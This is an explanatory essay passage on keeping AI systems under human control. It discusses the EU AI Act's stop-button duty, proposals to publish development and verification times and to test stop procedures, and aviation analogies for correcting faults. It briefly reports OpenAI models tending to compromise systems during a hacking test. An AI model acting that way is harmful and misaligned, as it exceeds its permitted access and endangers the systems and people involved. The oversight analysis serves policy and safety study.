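The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit decisions, to give the people overseeing them a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. After an amendment in 2026, this duty applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The safe state matters because stopping a system does not undo what it has already done, as with Knight Capital's unwanted shares. The Act exempts testing before release, so it would not have covered an internal evaluation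 like the one in July.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long each new system took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule for what must be complete before the next step begins. They stress that comparing the two times can serve as a warning but does not set a threshold. This is consistent with control theory, because the delay that a loop can tolerate depends on how strongly people correct and how fast the error grows. The rule is more useful than the comparison because it would apply move-and-wait to whole generations of AI systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want laboratories to test their stop procedures under independent observation, or admit that they have not.

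Aviation gives some grounds for optimism, because engineers reduced PIO largely by changing the aircraft. AI developers can also change what surrounds the person and the model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the public ChatGPT's surrounding software and instructions. The overseers were controlling the model together with that software and those instructions, much as the effective aircraft includes more than the airframe.

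However, aviation engineers had the advantage of a machine that behaved the same way on the next flight, which is why Boeing could find the 777's fault by repeating one exercise. A developer could try something similar by planting a known fault in a system, having its overseers find and fix it, and recording how long they took and whether the fix produced the opposite fault. The developer could test the argument directly by varying how old the overseers' data was and how large a fix they could make.
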